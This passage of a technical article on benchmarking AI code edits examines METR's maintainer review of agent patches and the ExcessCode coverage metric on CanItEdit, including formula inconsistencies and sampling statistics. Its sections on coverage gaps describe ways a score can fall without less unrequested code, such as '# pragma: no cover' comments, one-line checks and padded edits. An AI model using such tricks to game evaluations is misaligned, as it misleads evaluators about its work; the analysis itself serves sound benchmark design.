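The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue or had bugs in the solution. Some solved it but broke other code. The rest worked but fell short on code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Maintainers would merge only a slightly larger share of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer of Opus 4's patches failed the tests and more fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

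Code quality in this sense covers more than excess code, since a short patch can still break the project's conventions. The study may also understate how much needless material the agents produced, because METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review.

METR's result looks far worse than Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% wrong patches, mainly because the maintainers applied a higher standard and could reject code that worked. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the reviews more lenient in that respect. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it suggests that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

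The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, to see whether the benchmark had rejected any correct ones. These patches covered 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch among them. Wrong rejections therefore seem to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, where developers had already removed many unfair tests. EDIT-Bench has had no comparable screening.

The gap between working code and acceptable code hasn't closed since METR's study, in which the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snorkel AI (2026) publishes two scores for its Senior SWE-Bench, a set of demanding software tasks. The "basic" solve rate counts solutions that pass the tests, and the "tasteful" rate also takes account of code quality, including bloat. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1%. Its tasteful rate on Snorkel AI's website in September was 34.7%, the same as for three other leading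 models. Because the two figures date from different months, their difference only roughly indicates how many passing solutions fell short on quality.

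## ExcessCode: how untested changes are counted

ExcessCode uses line coverage to detect unrequested code. If a completion passes every test but some of the lines the model added never ran, those lines weren't needed to pass. If the tests also cover everything the task requires, the lines that never ran were probably unnecessary.

CanItEdit is built to support this inference. Its tests run every line of the reference edit, so each problem has at least one solution with no unrun lines. In the running example, that solution is completion A. Completion B has an unrun line because its type check raises an error only when the input isn't a list, and both tests use lists. The inference depends on the quality of the tests, and it can fail in both directions.

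### The calculation

The score takes five steps:

1. Discard every completion that fails a test.
2. Run the tests on each remaining completion under Coverage.py and count the changed lines that never ran.
3. Divide that count by the number of changed lines.
4. Average the results over the problem's passing completions.
5. Average again over all problems with at least one passing completion.

As a formula, this is

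```
ExcessCode = (1/|S|) · Σ over problems i in S of [ (1/c_i) · Σ over passes j of u_ij / d_ij ]
```

where S is the set of problems with at least one pass, c_i is the number of passing completions for problem i, and u_ij and d_ij are the unrun changed lines and all changed lines in the j-th of them. Lower is better.

The first step is necessary because a failed test can stop the run early, making lines that later tests would have reached look unused. Cassano and colleagues give an example in which EditCoder-33b had to speed up a program that ranks documents for a search. They considered a variable that holds the length of a document superfluous, but the edit failed the tests, so it has no ExcessCode score. ExcessCode would not have counted the variable in a passing edit either, because it was already in the original code and the line that sets it runs on every call to the scoring method.

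For the running example, the scores are:

| Completion | Unrun changed lines | Changed lines | Score | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the two lines needed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B: adds a type check | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 6 |
| C: rewrites the body | 0 | 3 (7 with removed lines) | 0 | 2 |
| D: returns `None` | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 4 |

The mean over the 16 passes is 6 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.094.

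The type check makes up half of the lines that B adds, but B scores 0.25 instead of 0.5 because only the `raise` line never runs. The `if` line above it runs on every call. C scores 0 because the tests run all three of its new lines.

Every solved problem has the same weight in the final average, however many of its completions passed. If only one of a problem's 20 completions passes, that completion alone sets the problem's score.

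### Three versions of the formula

The paper's appendix gives a short Python listing for the calculation, but the listing doesn't match the definition. It finds the unrun lines with `coverage report -m`, a Coverage.py command that prints their line numbers. It counts changed lines by taking the length of what `Differ.compare` returns, a function in Python's difflib library that compares two texts line by line.

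The listing fails with an error as printed because `Differ.compare` returns a generator, which has no length. Converting the generator to a list would fix the error, but the list would also include unchanged lines. For B, it would hold four added lines and five unchanged ones, so the score would be 1/9 instead of 1/4. The score would also depend on the length of the file, so the same four-line addition to a 100-line program would score 1/104.

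An early version of the paper, written when the benchmark had 54 tasks, uses a third formula. Cassano and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of superfluous code, which they measure by line coverage of the whole generated program. They take the median within each problem and then average the medians. As written, the formula averages the coverage itself, which would give values near 100. Nearly all the scores in their table are below 3, so the table must show the percentage of lines not covered.

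The three versions give different results for the running example:

| Version | Score for B | Score for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: share of changed lines, mean of the passes | 25% | 9.4% |
| Appendix listing, repaired: share of all lines in the comparison, mean of the passes | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Early version: share of all executable lines, median of the passes | 11.1% | 0% |

The median is 0 because 10 of the 16 passing completions have no unrun lines. It is 0 whenever fewer than half of a problem's passing completions contain extra code. This may be why several models in the early results, including GPT-4, score exactly 0.0 on lazy instructions.

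### Units

ExcessCode is a share of changed lines, and neither the definition nor the listing multiplies it by 100, so scores should fall between 0 and 1. However, some of the averages that Cassano and colleagues published are above 1, reaching 2.79 in the final paper and 24.0 in the early version. This suggests that the published figures are percentages.

The completion with the unrequested `unflatten` method supports reading ExcessCode as a percentage. EditCoder-1.3b changed the three lines of `flatten` that it needed to change and added six lines for `unflatten`. Cassano and colleagues score this completion 66.67, which matches six of nine lines as a percentage. The score is too large to be a fraction, and a line count for a single completion would be a whole number.

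The value fits six unrun lines out of nine changed ones, if blank lines don't count. Coverage.py would normally count only the five lines inside `unflatten` as unrun, giving 5/9, or 55.6%, because Python runs a method's `def` line when it creates the class, even if nothing ever calls the method. The other two formulas are further off. The new program has 23 executable lines, so the early version's formula gives 5/23, or 21.7%, and the repaired listing gives at most 16%. The example therefore supports the written definition, with percentages as the unit, but whoever worked it out may have counted the lines by hand.

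The public documentation doesn't make clear which formula produced the published tables. The *CanItEdit* code repository, by Cassano, Li and colleagues, includes the program that evaluates completions, but its README doesn't define the score. Running that program is a better way to get comparable figures than reconstructing it from the appendix. The version of Coverage.py could also matter, since the tool determines which lines are executable. The repository's catalogue entry on ecosyste.ms, *canitedit*, lists version 7.3.2 as a requirement.

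The units matter most when someone interprets a single score. GPT-4's ExcessCode with descriptive instructions was 0.15. If that were a fraction, 15% of the changed lines would never have run, but as a percentage it means about one line in 670.

Very few problems can produce averages this small. Suppose GPT-4 passed at least once on 80 problems. If one of them scored 9.4%, like the running example, and the other 79 scored 0, the average would be 0.12%.

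### The original results

GPT-4's ExcessCode score of 0.15 and its pass@1 of 63.33% come from the same evaluation on the full benchmark. Both are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a 2023 model.

Cassano and colleagues found that feature additions (the adaptive tasks) tended to produce the most excess code, while bug fixes tended to produce little. A plausible reason is that the model has to decide how many methods and safety checks to write when it adds a feature. A bug fix mostly alters lines the program already used, which the tests will usually run.

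In the early version, they also concluded that larger models produce less excess code. Their table gives only partial support:

| Model family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditCoder (1.3b, 6.7b, 33b) | 2.04 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct (1.3b, 6.7b, 33b) | 1.02 | 0.19 | 1.53 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct (7b, 13b, 34b) | 0.12 | 2.52 | 0.37 |

These scores are for descriptive instructions, and the sizes are in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only the EditCoder scores roughly fit the conclusion. In the DeepSeek family, the largest model had the most excess code, and in the CodeLlama family, the smallest had the least.

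The highest ExcessCode value in the early table is 24.0, for DeepSeek-Coder-Base-1.3b with lazy instructions. That model's pass@1 was 1.11%, or 12 of its 1,080 completions, so the 24.0 is based on only 12 edits and may reflect one unusual problem more than the model's general behavior.

Cassano and colleagues also used ExcessCode to choose a training method. They trained a DeepSeek model twice on the same edits, once to predict only the edited code and once to reproduce the original code and the instruction as well. The first method gave a pass@1 of 41.6% and an ExcessCode of 0.26, against 40.5% and 0.43 for the second. They present the lower ExcessCode as a benefit of the first method, but the difference is within the margin of error.

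### Later use

At least two later evaluations report ExcessCode. The first is *Granite Code Models* (2024), the paper on IBM's family of open coding models. It describes the score as a measure of how concise and precise the edits are, and gives results for seven models:

| Model | ExcessCode, descriptive | ExcessCode, lazy | pass@1, descriptive | pass@1, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 1.03 | 0.58 | 31.57% | 25.28% |
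| CodeLlama 7B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 33.23% | 24.80% |
| Granite 8B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 39.72% | 32.38% |
| Granite 20B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 40.52% | 29.72% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 41.09% | 29.85% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.05 | 0.43 | 46.28% | 37.90% |
| Granite 34B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50.28% | 37.28% |

With descriptive instructions, the models that passed more often also had less excess code, and only the largest Granite model was a clear exception. This pattern largely disappeared with lazy instructions. Of the two 34B models, CodeLlama had less excess code than Granite with descriptive instructions but much more with lazy ones, although their pass rates were close in both cases.

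The CodeLlama figures in *Granite Code Models* also differ from the original ones. For CodeLlama-34B-Instruct with descriptive instructions, Cassano and colleagues report an ExcessCode of 0.33, while *Granite Code Models* reports 0.05. Both teams sampled 20 completions per problem with the same settings. If the model solved about 60 problems at least once, one problem with an average excess of 17% in the first evaluation and none in the second would explain the whole gap. Differences in the prompts or in how excess code was counted could also have contributed.

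The other evaluation, in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025), tested whether a strong model can guide a weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Pro added comments to the original code explaining what to change, and a smaller model then made the edit. Hanmongkolchai adapted CanItEdit's evaluation program to run the smaller models with different software.

| Model | Descriptive: alone | Descriptive: with Gemini's comments | Lazy: alone | Lazy: with Gemini's comments |
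|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Comma | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Gemini's own scores were 0.31 and 0.41. ExcessCode fell in five of the six comparisons, but Hanmongkolchai discusses only the pass rates.

The comments may have lowered the scores by themselves. Any that a smaller model left in its output would count as changed lines when the evaluator compared the result with the original, but they could never count as unrun because Coverage.py doesn't treat comments as executable. Adding four such comments would lower B's score from 1/4 to 1/8, although its type check would be the same.

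The averages also cover different problems, because each model solved a different set. Judging by the pass@20 scores for lazy instructions, Gemini's ExcessCode average covers 91 problems and Comma's covers 11. Hanmongkolchai describes ExcessCode as a number of lines, an understandable reading because the original paper never states the unit clearly.

Other teams have used CanItEdit for pass@1 alone. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), on a family of open coding models, compares pass rates to show that a prompt formatted like a discussion of a software issue works well for editing. *Cascaded Code Editing* reports the number of tokens generated as well as pass rates. Token count indicates how much compute an edit takes, but a model that correctly copies a long file will use many tokens without adding anything unrequested.

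*SelfCodeAlign* (2024), a paper on having a model generate its own training examples, reports pass@1 separately for each type of change. The strongest model in its comparison, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, passed 46.6% of the time on adaptive tasks, 38.1% on corrective ones and 35.1% on perfective ones. Cassano and colleagues tended to find the most excess code in adaptive tasks, so the category where a model passes most often may also be the one where its passing edits contain the most unrequested code.

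## Where test coverage and excess code part ways

ExcessCode treats a changed line that the tests never run as code nobody asked for. That inference depends on three premises:

1. The tests run all the code that the instruction calls for.
2. The tests don't run code that the instruction doesn't call for.
3. The size of the edit is a fair number to divide by.

ExcessCode misses unrequested code that the tests run, and it counts requested code as excess if the tests don't run it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* makes both objections, arguing that coverage measures conflate "executed by tests" with "required by the task". The choice of denominator also lets a model lower its score by changing more code.

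### Unrequested code that runs

Completion C rewrites the whole body of `average` and still scores 0, although edits that go far beyond the necessary change usually contain needless work. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs that changed much more than the known fix, and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes. C's score could be defended on similar grounds, since C is correct and using `sum` instead of a loop doesn't necessarily add anything.

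An unrequested check can also consist entirely of lines that run. Completion E makes the requested change and adds a filter inside the loop:

```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if isinstance(p, (int, float)):
            total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

The tests run every line, so E scores 0. But Python programs often store money as `Decimal` values, which are neither `int` nor `float`. The original function averages them correctly, while E skips them all and returns 0. This is worse than B's type check, which at least stops with an error, but only B scores above 0.

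Even B's score depends on its layout. Python allows a short `if` and the statement it controls to share a line:

```python
    if not isinstance(prices, list): raise TypeError("prices must be a list")
```

Coverage.py records line numbers, and this line runs on every call, so the score falls from 0.25 to 0. Spreading the `raise` statement over three lines lowers the score to 1/6, or 0.17, because the diff now has six added lines instead of four. The `raise` is still one missed statement, and the report counts missed statements, according to Coverage.py's *Coverage summary*. A code formatter could make either change without affecting what the program does.

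Several other kinds of unrequested change add little or nothing to the count:

| Unrequested change | Lines that count as unrun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | None, if the tests run the code | The renamed lines still run |
| Deleting code | None | The new file doesn't contain the deleted lines |
| Adding comments or docstrings | None | Coverage.py doesn't treat them as executable |
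| Logging a message on every call | None | The line runs on every call |
| Adding an unused import | None | The line runs when Python loads the file |
| Adding an unused helper function | Only its body | The `def` line runs when Python loads the file |

According to Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help*, `class` lines also run when Python loads the file, so a file can have moderate coverage before anyone writes a test for it. An unused three-line helper therefore scores 2/3 for excess code instead of 1, and an unused class that only lists constants scores 0.

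*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* gives an example that combines several of these changes. A date parser raises an error on an empty string, and the requested fix is to return `None` instead. An imaginary agent makes the fix but also adds a type check and a log message and renames a variable. The tests would normally run the log message and the renamed lines, so coverage could reveal only the type check, and only the branch that runs when the check fails.

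A comment can also remove code from the count. By default, Coverage.py ignores any line marked `# pragma: no cover`, and the whole block if that line opens one. B would score 0 if the first line of its type check had this comment. Programmers use the comment for code they don't expect their tests to run, such as debugging code, and a model trained on public code may add it too.

Since version 7.10.0, Coverage.py has also ignored lines that contain only `...`, which programmers use as a placeholder for a function body. An unused placeholder function can still raise the excess code score under the older version that Ecosyste.ms lists for CanItEdit.

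These gaps make low scores on bug fixes hard to interpret. When Cassano and colleagues split their results by type of change, GPT-3.5-Turbo and EditCoder-6.7b both had an ExcessCode of 0.00 on corrective tasks. GPT-4 scored 0.05 on corrective tasks and 0.31 on adaptive ones. The models may have made fewer unnecessary changes when fixing bugs, but they could also have rewritten every faulty function in full and still scored 0, as long as the tests ran the new lines.

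### Requested code that never runs

Suppose the instruction had been "Return 0 for an empty list, and raise a TypeError for anything that isn't a list." B would then be exactly what the user wanted, but with the same two tests it would still score 0.25, because the calculation doesn't use the instruction.

Error handling is especially prone to this problem, because a test has to create the error, for example by removing a file or cutting a connection, before the handler runs. But it can happen with any request that the tests check too loosely. In one EDIT-Bench problem that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined, the tests check for a `fill` setting that was already hard-coded in the original. They never run the new code that chooses the colour and checks the boundaries. ExcessCode would count those lines as excess even though they are the main part of the edit.

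CanItEdit guards against such cases by requiring the tests to run every line of the reference edit. If B were the reference, the automated check would reject the problem until someone added a test that uses a tuple or another non-list as input. The tests may still not run every line of a correct solution that works differently from the reference.

For example, suppose the instruction is "Add a function that returns the median price." The reference edit calls `median` from Python's `statistics` module, so a single test runs all of it. The test checks that the median of `[5, 1, 3]` is 3. A model might instead write the calculation out:

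```python
def median(prices):
    ordered = sorted(prices)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

The last line handles lists of even length. The test uses a list of three items, so that line never runs and the edit's ExcessCode score is 1/6, or 0.17. Without the line, the function would return `None` for every list of even length, but it would still pass the test and its score would improve to 0. The broken function would therefore score better than the correct one on ExcessCode and the same on pass@1.

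### Larger edits can score lower

Completion F combines C's rewrite with B's type check:

```python
def average(prices):
    if not isinstance(prices, list):
        raise TypeError("prices must be a list")
    count = len(prices)
    result = sum(prices) / count if count else 0
    return result
```

F removes four lines and adds five, and only the `raise` line never runs. Its score is 1/9, or 0.11, less than half of B's 0.25. F contains the same unrequested check as B and also rewrites the rest of the function, so a reviewer has more to read. Counting only added lines gives 1/5, or 0.20, still lower than B's score.

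In general, if an edit has u unrun lines among d changed lines, then changing m more lines that run, or that can't run, gives

```
u / (d + m)
```

which is smaller than u/d whenever u is above 0. If the six copies of B in the running example were copies of F instead, the model's ExcessCode for the problem would fall from 9.4% to 4.2%.

The effect can be much larger in long edits. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 changed 65 lines in total to fix a one-line bug. If ten of those lines had never run, the edit would have scored 15%, below the 25% that B scored for a single unrun line.

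Some CanItEdit tasks need a change of a line or two, and others need a new set of classes. Longer tasks give a model more chances to add unnecessary code, so it makes sense to measure excess code as a ratio. But the denominator is the size of the model's own edit, which includes any excess.

### Why the measure suits CanItEdit better

On CanItEdit, a positive excess code score is reasonable evidence that an edit contains something unnecessary. The tests run the reference edit in full, so a necessary line can count as excess only if the model's solution differs from the reference in a way that the tests don't reach. This is less likely because, according to Cassano and colleagues, the test suites include property-based tests and fuzzing, which try many automatically generated inputs. A property-based test of the `median` function, for example, would almost certainly include lists of even length.

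The evaluator also doesn't have to compare a completion with the reference edit, and needs only the original code, the completion and the tests. A model can therefore choose a different algorithm or different variable names without a penalty, as long as the tests run its code. This is useful for adding features, where there may be dozens of sensible solutions and no obvious smallest one. The method adds little computation, since the evaluator already runs the tests to calculate pass@1, and a reviewer can use the list of unrun lines to decide where to look.

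A score of 0 is much weaker evidence, because a complete rewrite can also score 0. Small differences between low scores are also doubtful. In Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's audit, the tests ran an average of 99.8% of CanItEdit's reference code, not the promised 100%. Over 105 problems, that shortfall of 0.2 percentage points could come from one problem with about a fifth of its lines unrun, but GPT-4's ExcessCode was only 0.15%. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages have different denominators and the edits may not have changed the missed lines. Still, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between two models could come from the tests.

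On a benchmark with thin tests, even a high ExcessCode score is weak evidence of unnecessary code. In the same audit, EDIT-Bench's tests left an average of 35.1% of the edited lines unrun, and ExcessCode would count all of them. Some may well be unnecessary, but others are requested code that the tests check without running. On the 11 problems where the tests run none of the edited lines, almost any passing edit would get close to the worst possible score, however small and precise it was.

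Evaluators often can't tell in advance whether a benchmark is suitable for ExcessCode. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a survey that found only 8.7% of test-based code benchmarks report test coverage. Before using ExcessCode on another benchmark, evaluators should run its tests on known good edits. If the tests leave many lines of those edits unrun, a model's score will mostly reflect gaps in test coverage.

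### Possible repairs

An evaluator can keep the coverage approach but change what it counts. The main options are to count only lines that the model changed and the tests didn't run, to use branch coverage, or to report a number of lines instead of a share.

Counting only the changed lines keeps old code from affecting a model's score. Cassano and colleagues' definition includes this restriction, but the code listing in their appendix counts the missed lines in the whole file, using Coverage.py's report. This makes little difference on CanItEdit, where the tests run almost all of the code that should stay. But if the tests ran only 40% of a file with 200 executable lines, the listing would count 120 unrun lines against a perfect two-line edit. Dividing those by the two changed lines would give a score of 60, or 6,000%.

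The restriction has a small drawback. Suppose a model writes a new version of a function, redirects every call from the old version to the new one and leaves the old version in the file. The old version is now dead code, but only the whole-file count would include it because the model didn't change its lines.

*Branch coverage*, an optional setting in Coverage.py, records whether the program has taken both paths from each condition. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* gives the example of an `if` statement whose condition is always true during the tests. All the lines run, so line coverage is complete, but the program never skips the indented line, and branch coverage reports that missing jump. It would also expose the filter in E, because both prices in the test are integers and the check never fails.

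Branch coverage therefore catches some unrequested checks that line coverage misses. It doesn't help with renames, comments or log messages, which involve no condition. It can also count more requested code as excess, because the tests must take both sides of every condition the user wanted. CanItEdit's automated check requires only line coverage, so even its reference edits may contain branches that the tests miss. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, who regard branch coverage as a stronger check on a test suite, cite a study that found only 74.4% branch coverage in widely used code benchmarks, despite high line coverage. An evaluator who used branch coverage to measure excess would first have to add tests until they covered every branch in the reference edits.

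*Absolute counts* remove the reward for larger edits. B and F each have one unrun line, so they tie. The mean for the running problem is 6/16, or 0.375 unrun lines per passing completion, and it stays the same if every B becomes an F. But counts are harder to compare across tasks, because a few long tasks can dominate the average. Dividing by the size of the reference edit would correct for this without letting the model affect the denominator. The reference edit for `average` changes two lines, so B and F would both score 0.5. This works only when a reference edit exists, and it is too lenient if the reference is longer than necessary.

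The results for the completions that pass are:

| Completion | ExcessCode | Unrun changed lines | Missed branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the two lines needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: adds a type check | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C: rewrites the body | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: adds a filter in the loop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F: rewrites the body and adds a type check | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

B's missed branch and its unrun line come from the same check, so adding the two columns would count that check twice. None of the repairs separates C from A, because all of C's lines run and its only condition sits inside a single line, where Coverage.py doesn't track branches. To detect C's rewrite, an evaluator has to compare it with a smaller edit that also works.

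## Sampling settings and variation between completions

Pass@1 and ExcessCode both vary by chance and depend on the sampling settings the evaluator chooses. Jiang and colleagues point out that two completions of the same prompt can differ by one variable name or use entirely different algorithms. In the running example, another 20 completions from the model might include nine copies of B instead of six, and a different number might pass.

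### Temperature, top-p and the number of completions

A model writes code one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a raw score u, and the *temperature* T controls how strongly the sampler favours tokens with high scores. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hot or Cold?*, a study of sampling for code generation, give the standard formula:

```
probability of token i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)
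```

Suppose a model has just written `return` in the new branch of `average`. At temperature 1, it would continue with `0` 80% of the time and `None` 20% of the time, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of `0`. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.2, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of `None` falls to about 0.1%. At 0.8, the odds are 5.7 to 1, and the chance of `None` is 15%.

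*Top-p* then cuts off the unlikely tokens. The sampler keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and picks from that set. With a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95, `0` reaches the threshold alone, so the model can't write `None`. With a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9, `0` has a probability of only 85%, so `None` stays in the set.

A low temperature helps only if the model's first choice is right. If `None` led the alternative by 60% to 40%, a temperature of 0.2 would raise its share to 88%. Lowering the temperature tends to push each problem's chance of success towards 0 or 1, and pass@1 rises only if the gains outweigh the losses. Problems also differ in how sensitive they are to temperature. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), which used 20 programming problems, the model did well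 at temperature 0 on several functions, such as a test for cycles in a graph, but its success on them fell quickly as the temperature rose.

Temperature should affect excess code too. An unrequested check or method begins when the model opens a new block of code, where its predictions tend to be uncertain. *Hot or Cold?* ranked the tokens in known solutions by how hard they were for a small code model to predict. The first token of a block was on average harder than about 80% of the tokens in the same solution. If a model is slightly more likely to leave out the extra block, a higher temperature will make it add the block more often. A low temperature will make the excess more consistent when the model is more likely to add the block.

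Sampling more completions per problem (n) makes the pass@1 estimate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. It does affect which problems count toward ExcessCode, because a problem is included only if at least one completion passes. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has an 18% chance of being included with 20 completions and a 63% chance with 100.

Temperature and top-p also interact. *PennyCoder* (2025), a paper on a model that writes quantum programs, reports a pass rate at temperature 1 of 5.68% with a top-p of 1.0 and 33.33% with a top-p of 0.5. A paper that gives the temperature but not the top-p therefore omits a setting that can greatly affect the pass rate.

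The customary temperature and top-p values come from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For a model with 679 million parameters, the paper found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where variety helps because only one completion has to pass. It used a top-p of 0.95 throughout. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) still used similar values for single attempts, with a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.95.

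### CanItEdit at two settings

Cassano and colleagues ran ten of their models twice, with different settings:

| | Main evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Completions per problem | 20 | 100 |
| Mean ExcessCode, descriptive instructions | 0.392 | 0.507 |
| Mean ExcessCode, lazy instructions | 0.235 | 0.449 |

The paper describes the fall in pass@1 for open models as 2–3 points, but the individual drops range from 0.2 to 3.8 points and average about two. Of the two closed models, GPT-4 gained less than a point, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 0.3 points with descriptive instructions and 1.8 with lazy ones.

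Cassano and colleagues attribute the extra excess code to the wider range of completions at the higher settings. That is plausible, since 16 of the 20 ExcessCode averages rose. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the rise came from temperature, because all three settings changed. The lower top-p should have narrowed the range of completions, while the larger sample brought harder problems into the average. EditCoder-33b solved 86 descriptive problems at least once, but judging by its pass@10, ten completions per problem from the same run would have solved only about 77. The extra nine are problems it rarely solves, and each counts as much towards ExcessCode as a problem it always solves.

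More than half of the rise for lazy instructions also comes from one model, EditCoder-1.3b, which went from 0.20 to 1.47, with a standard error of 1.20. Without that model, the mean would have risen from 0.24 to 0.34. To measure the effect of temperature, an evaluator would have to change only the temperature and average over the same problems at both temperatures.

### How precise a pass@1 score is

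A pass@1 score would change if the benchmark contained different problems of the same kind, and it would change if the model generated new completions. For N problems with n completions each, its variance is

```
Var(p)/N  +  mean[p(1−p)]/(N·n)
```

where p is the model's true chance of passing a given problem. Var(p)/N comes from differences between problems, and mean[p(1−p)]/(N·n) from differences between completions. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

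GPT-4's 63.3% on CanItEdit's 105 descriptive problems shows how this works. Var(p) and mean[p(1−p)] always add up to the average p times one minus the average, which here is 0.633 × 0.367 = 0.232. With one completion per problem, the standard error is therefore √(0.232/105), or 4.7 percentage points, however the variance divides. Extra completions reduce only the term that contains n, so 4.7 points is also the maximum. How far the error falls below that depends on how much the problems differ:

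| Completions per problem | Each problem always or never solved | 74% of variance between problems | All problems equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |

The 74% is the median that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found on another coding benchmark. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition may narrow the intervals more at higher temperatures.

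Treating all completions as independent makes a score look far more precise than it is. For GPT-4's 2,100 edits, it gives a standard error of 1.1 points, about a quarter of the more realistic 4.1. In Zhou and colleagues' data, with only five runs per problem, the same assumption made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

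Variation between problems doesn't matter when someone cares only about these 105 problems, for example to check whether a software update has changed a model's results. The standard error for that purpose is at most 1.1 points with 20 completions per problem. The larger standard error applies for most readers, who want to know how the model would do on other edits.

An evaluator needs at least two completions per problem to estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between problems and how much from sampling. The variance of the measured pass rates overestimates Var(p), the variance of the true pass rates, because each measured rate includes sampling noise. Subtracting the average of p̂(1−p̂)/(n−1) across problems corrects for this, where p̂ is a problem's measured pass rate and n is the number of completions per problem.

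New problems do more for precision than new completions, but they cost more. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of completions per problem as

```
√( mean[p(1−p)] / Var(p)  ×  cost of a problem / cost of a completion )
```

With a variance ratio of 0.28, which is typical in their data, CanItEdit's 20 completions per problem would be the best choice if adding a problem cost about 1,400 times as much as adding a completion. That cost difference is plausible for problems that programmers write by hand and review in weekly meetings.

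### Comparing two models on the same problems

Two models that attempt the same problems tend to struggle with the same ones. A *paired comparison* uses this to remove much of the variation between problems. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts one model's pass rate from the other's, then averages the differences and calculates the standard error from their spread. In terms of variance,

```
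Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)
```

and the covariance is large when both models find the same problems hard.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. Wang separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from sampling the answers. For typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the effect of each method is:

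| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that reaches p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one completion | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many completions | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one completion | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many completions | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps much more in paired comparisons than in Zhou and colleagues' study, which looked at the precision of one model's score. Differences between problems account for most of the uncertainty in a single model's score. Pairing removes most of those differences, leaving mainly sampling noise, which extra completions can reduce. In Wang's example, two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training) were 1.7 standard errors apart in a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging over five successive checkpoints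 raised this to 3.5.

Temperature affects how much noise can be removed by averaging over several completions per problem. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it was prediction noise at 0.8, which this averaging can reduce, and data noise at 0.2, which it can't.

On CanItEdit, GPT-4 leads EditCoder-33b by 7.4 points with descriptive instructions. If 74% of each model's variance lies between problems, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 5.9 points, and the lead is inconclusive. If the two models' chances of solving each problem were also correlated at 0.8, the paired standard error would be 2.7 points, and the lead would be convincing. The 0.8 is only an illustration. Calculating the real correlation requires both models' results on each problem, so anyone who publishes a comparison should release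 those results along with the averages.

For benchmarks with one completion per problem, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. On the full EDIT-Bench set, Claude Sonnet 4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by five points, which is 2.4 standard errors if the 540 problems are independent. But the set consists of 108 problems, each in five languages. If all five versions always passed or failed together, the lead would be only 1.1 standard errors. The true figure is between 1.1 and 2.4.

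### Why ExcessCode is noisier

Most problems have an ExcessCode score of 0, and a few have a high one. This makes the average unstable, because it depends on whether the benchmark happens to include a problem that leads a model to write extra code.

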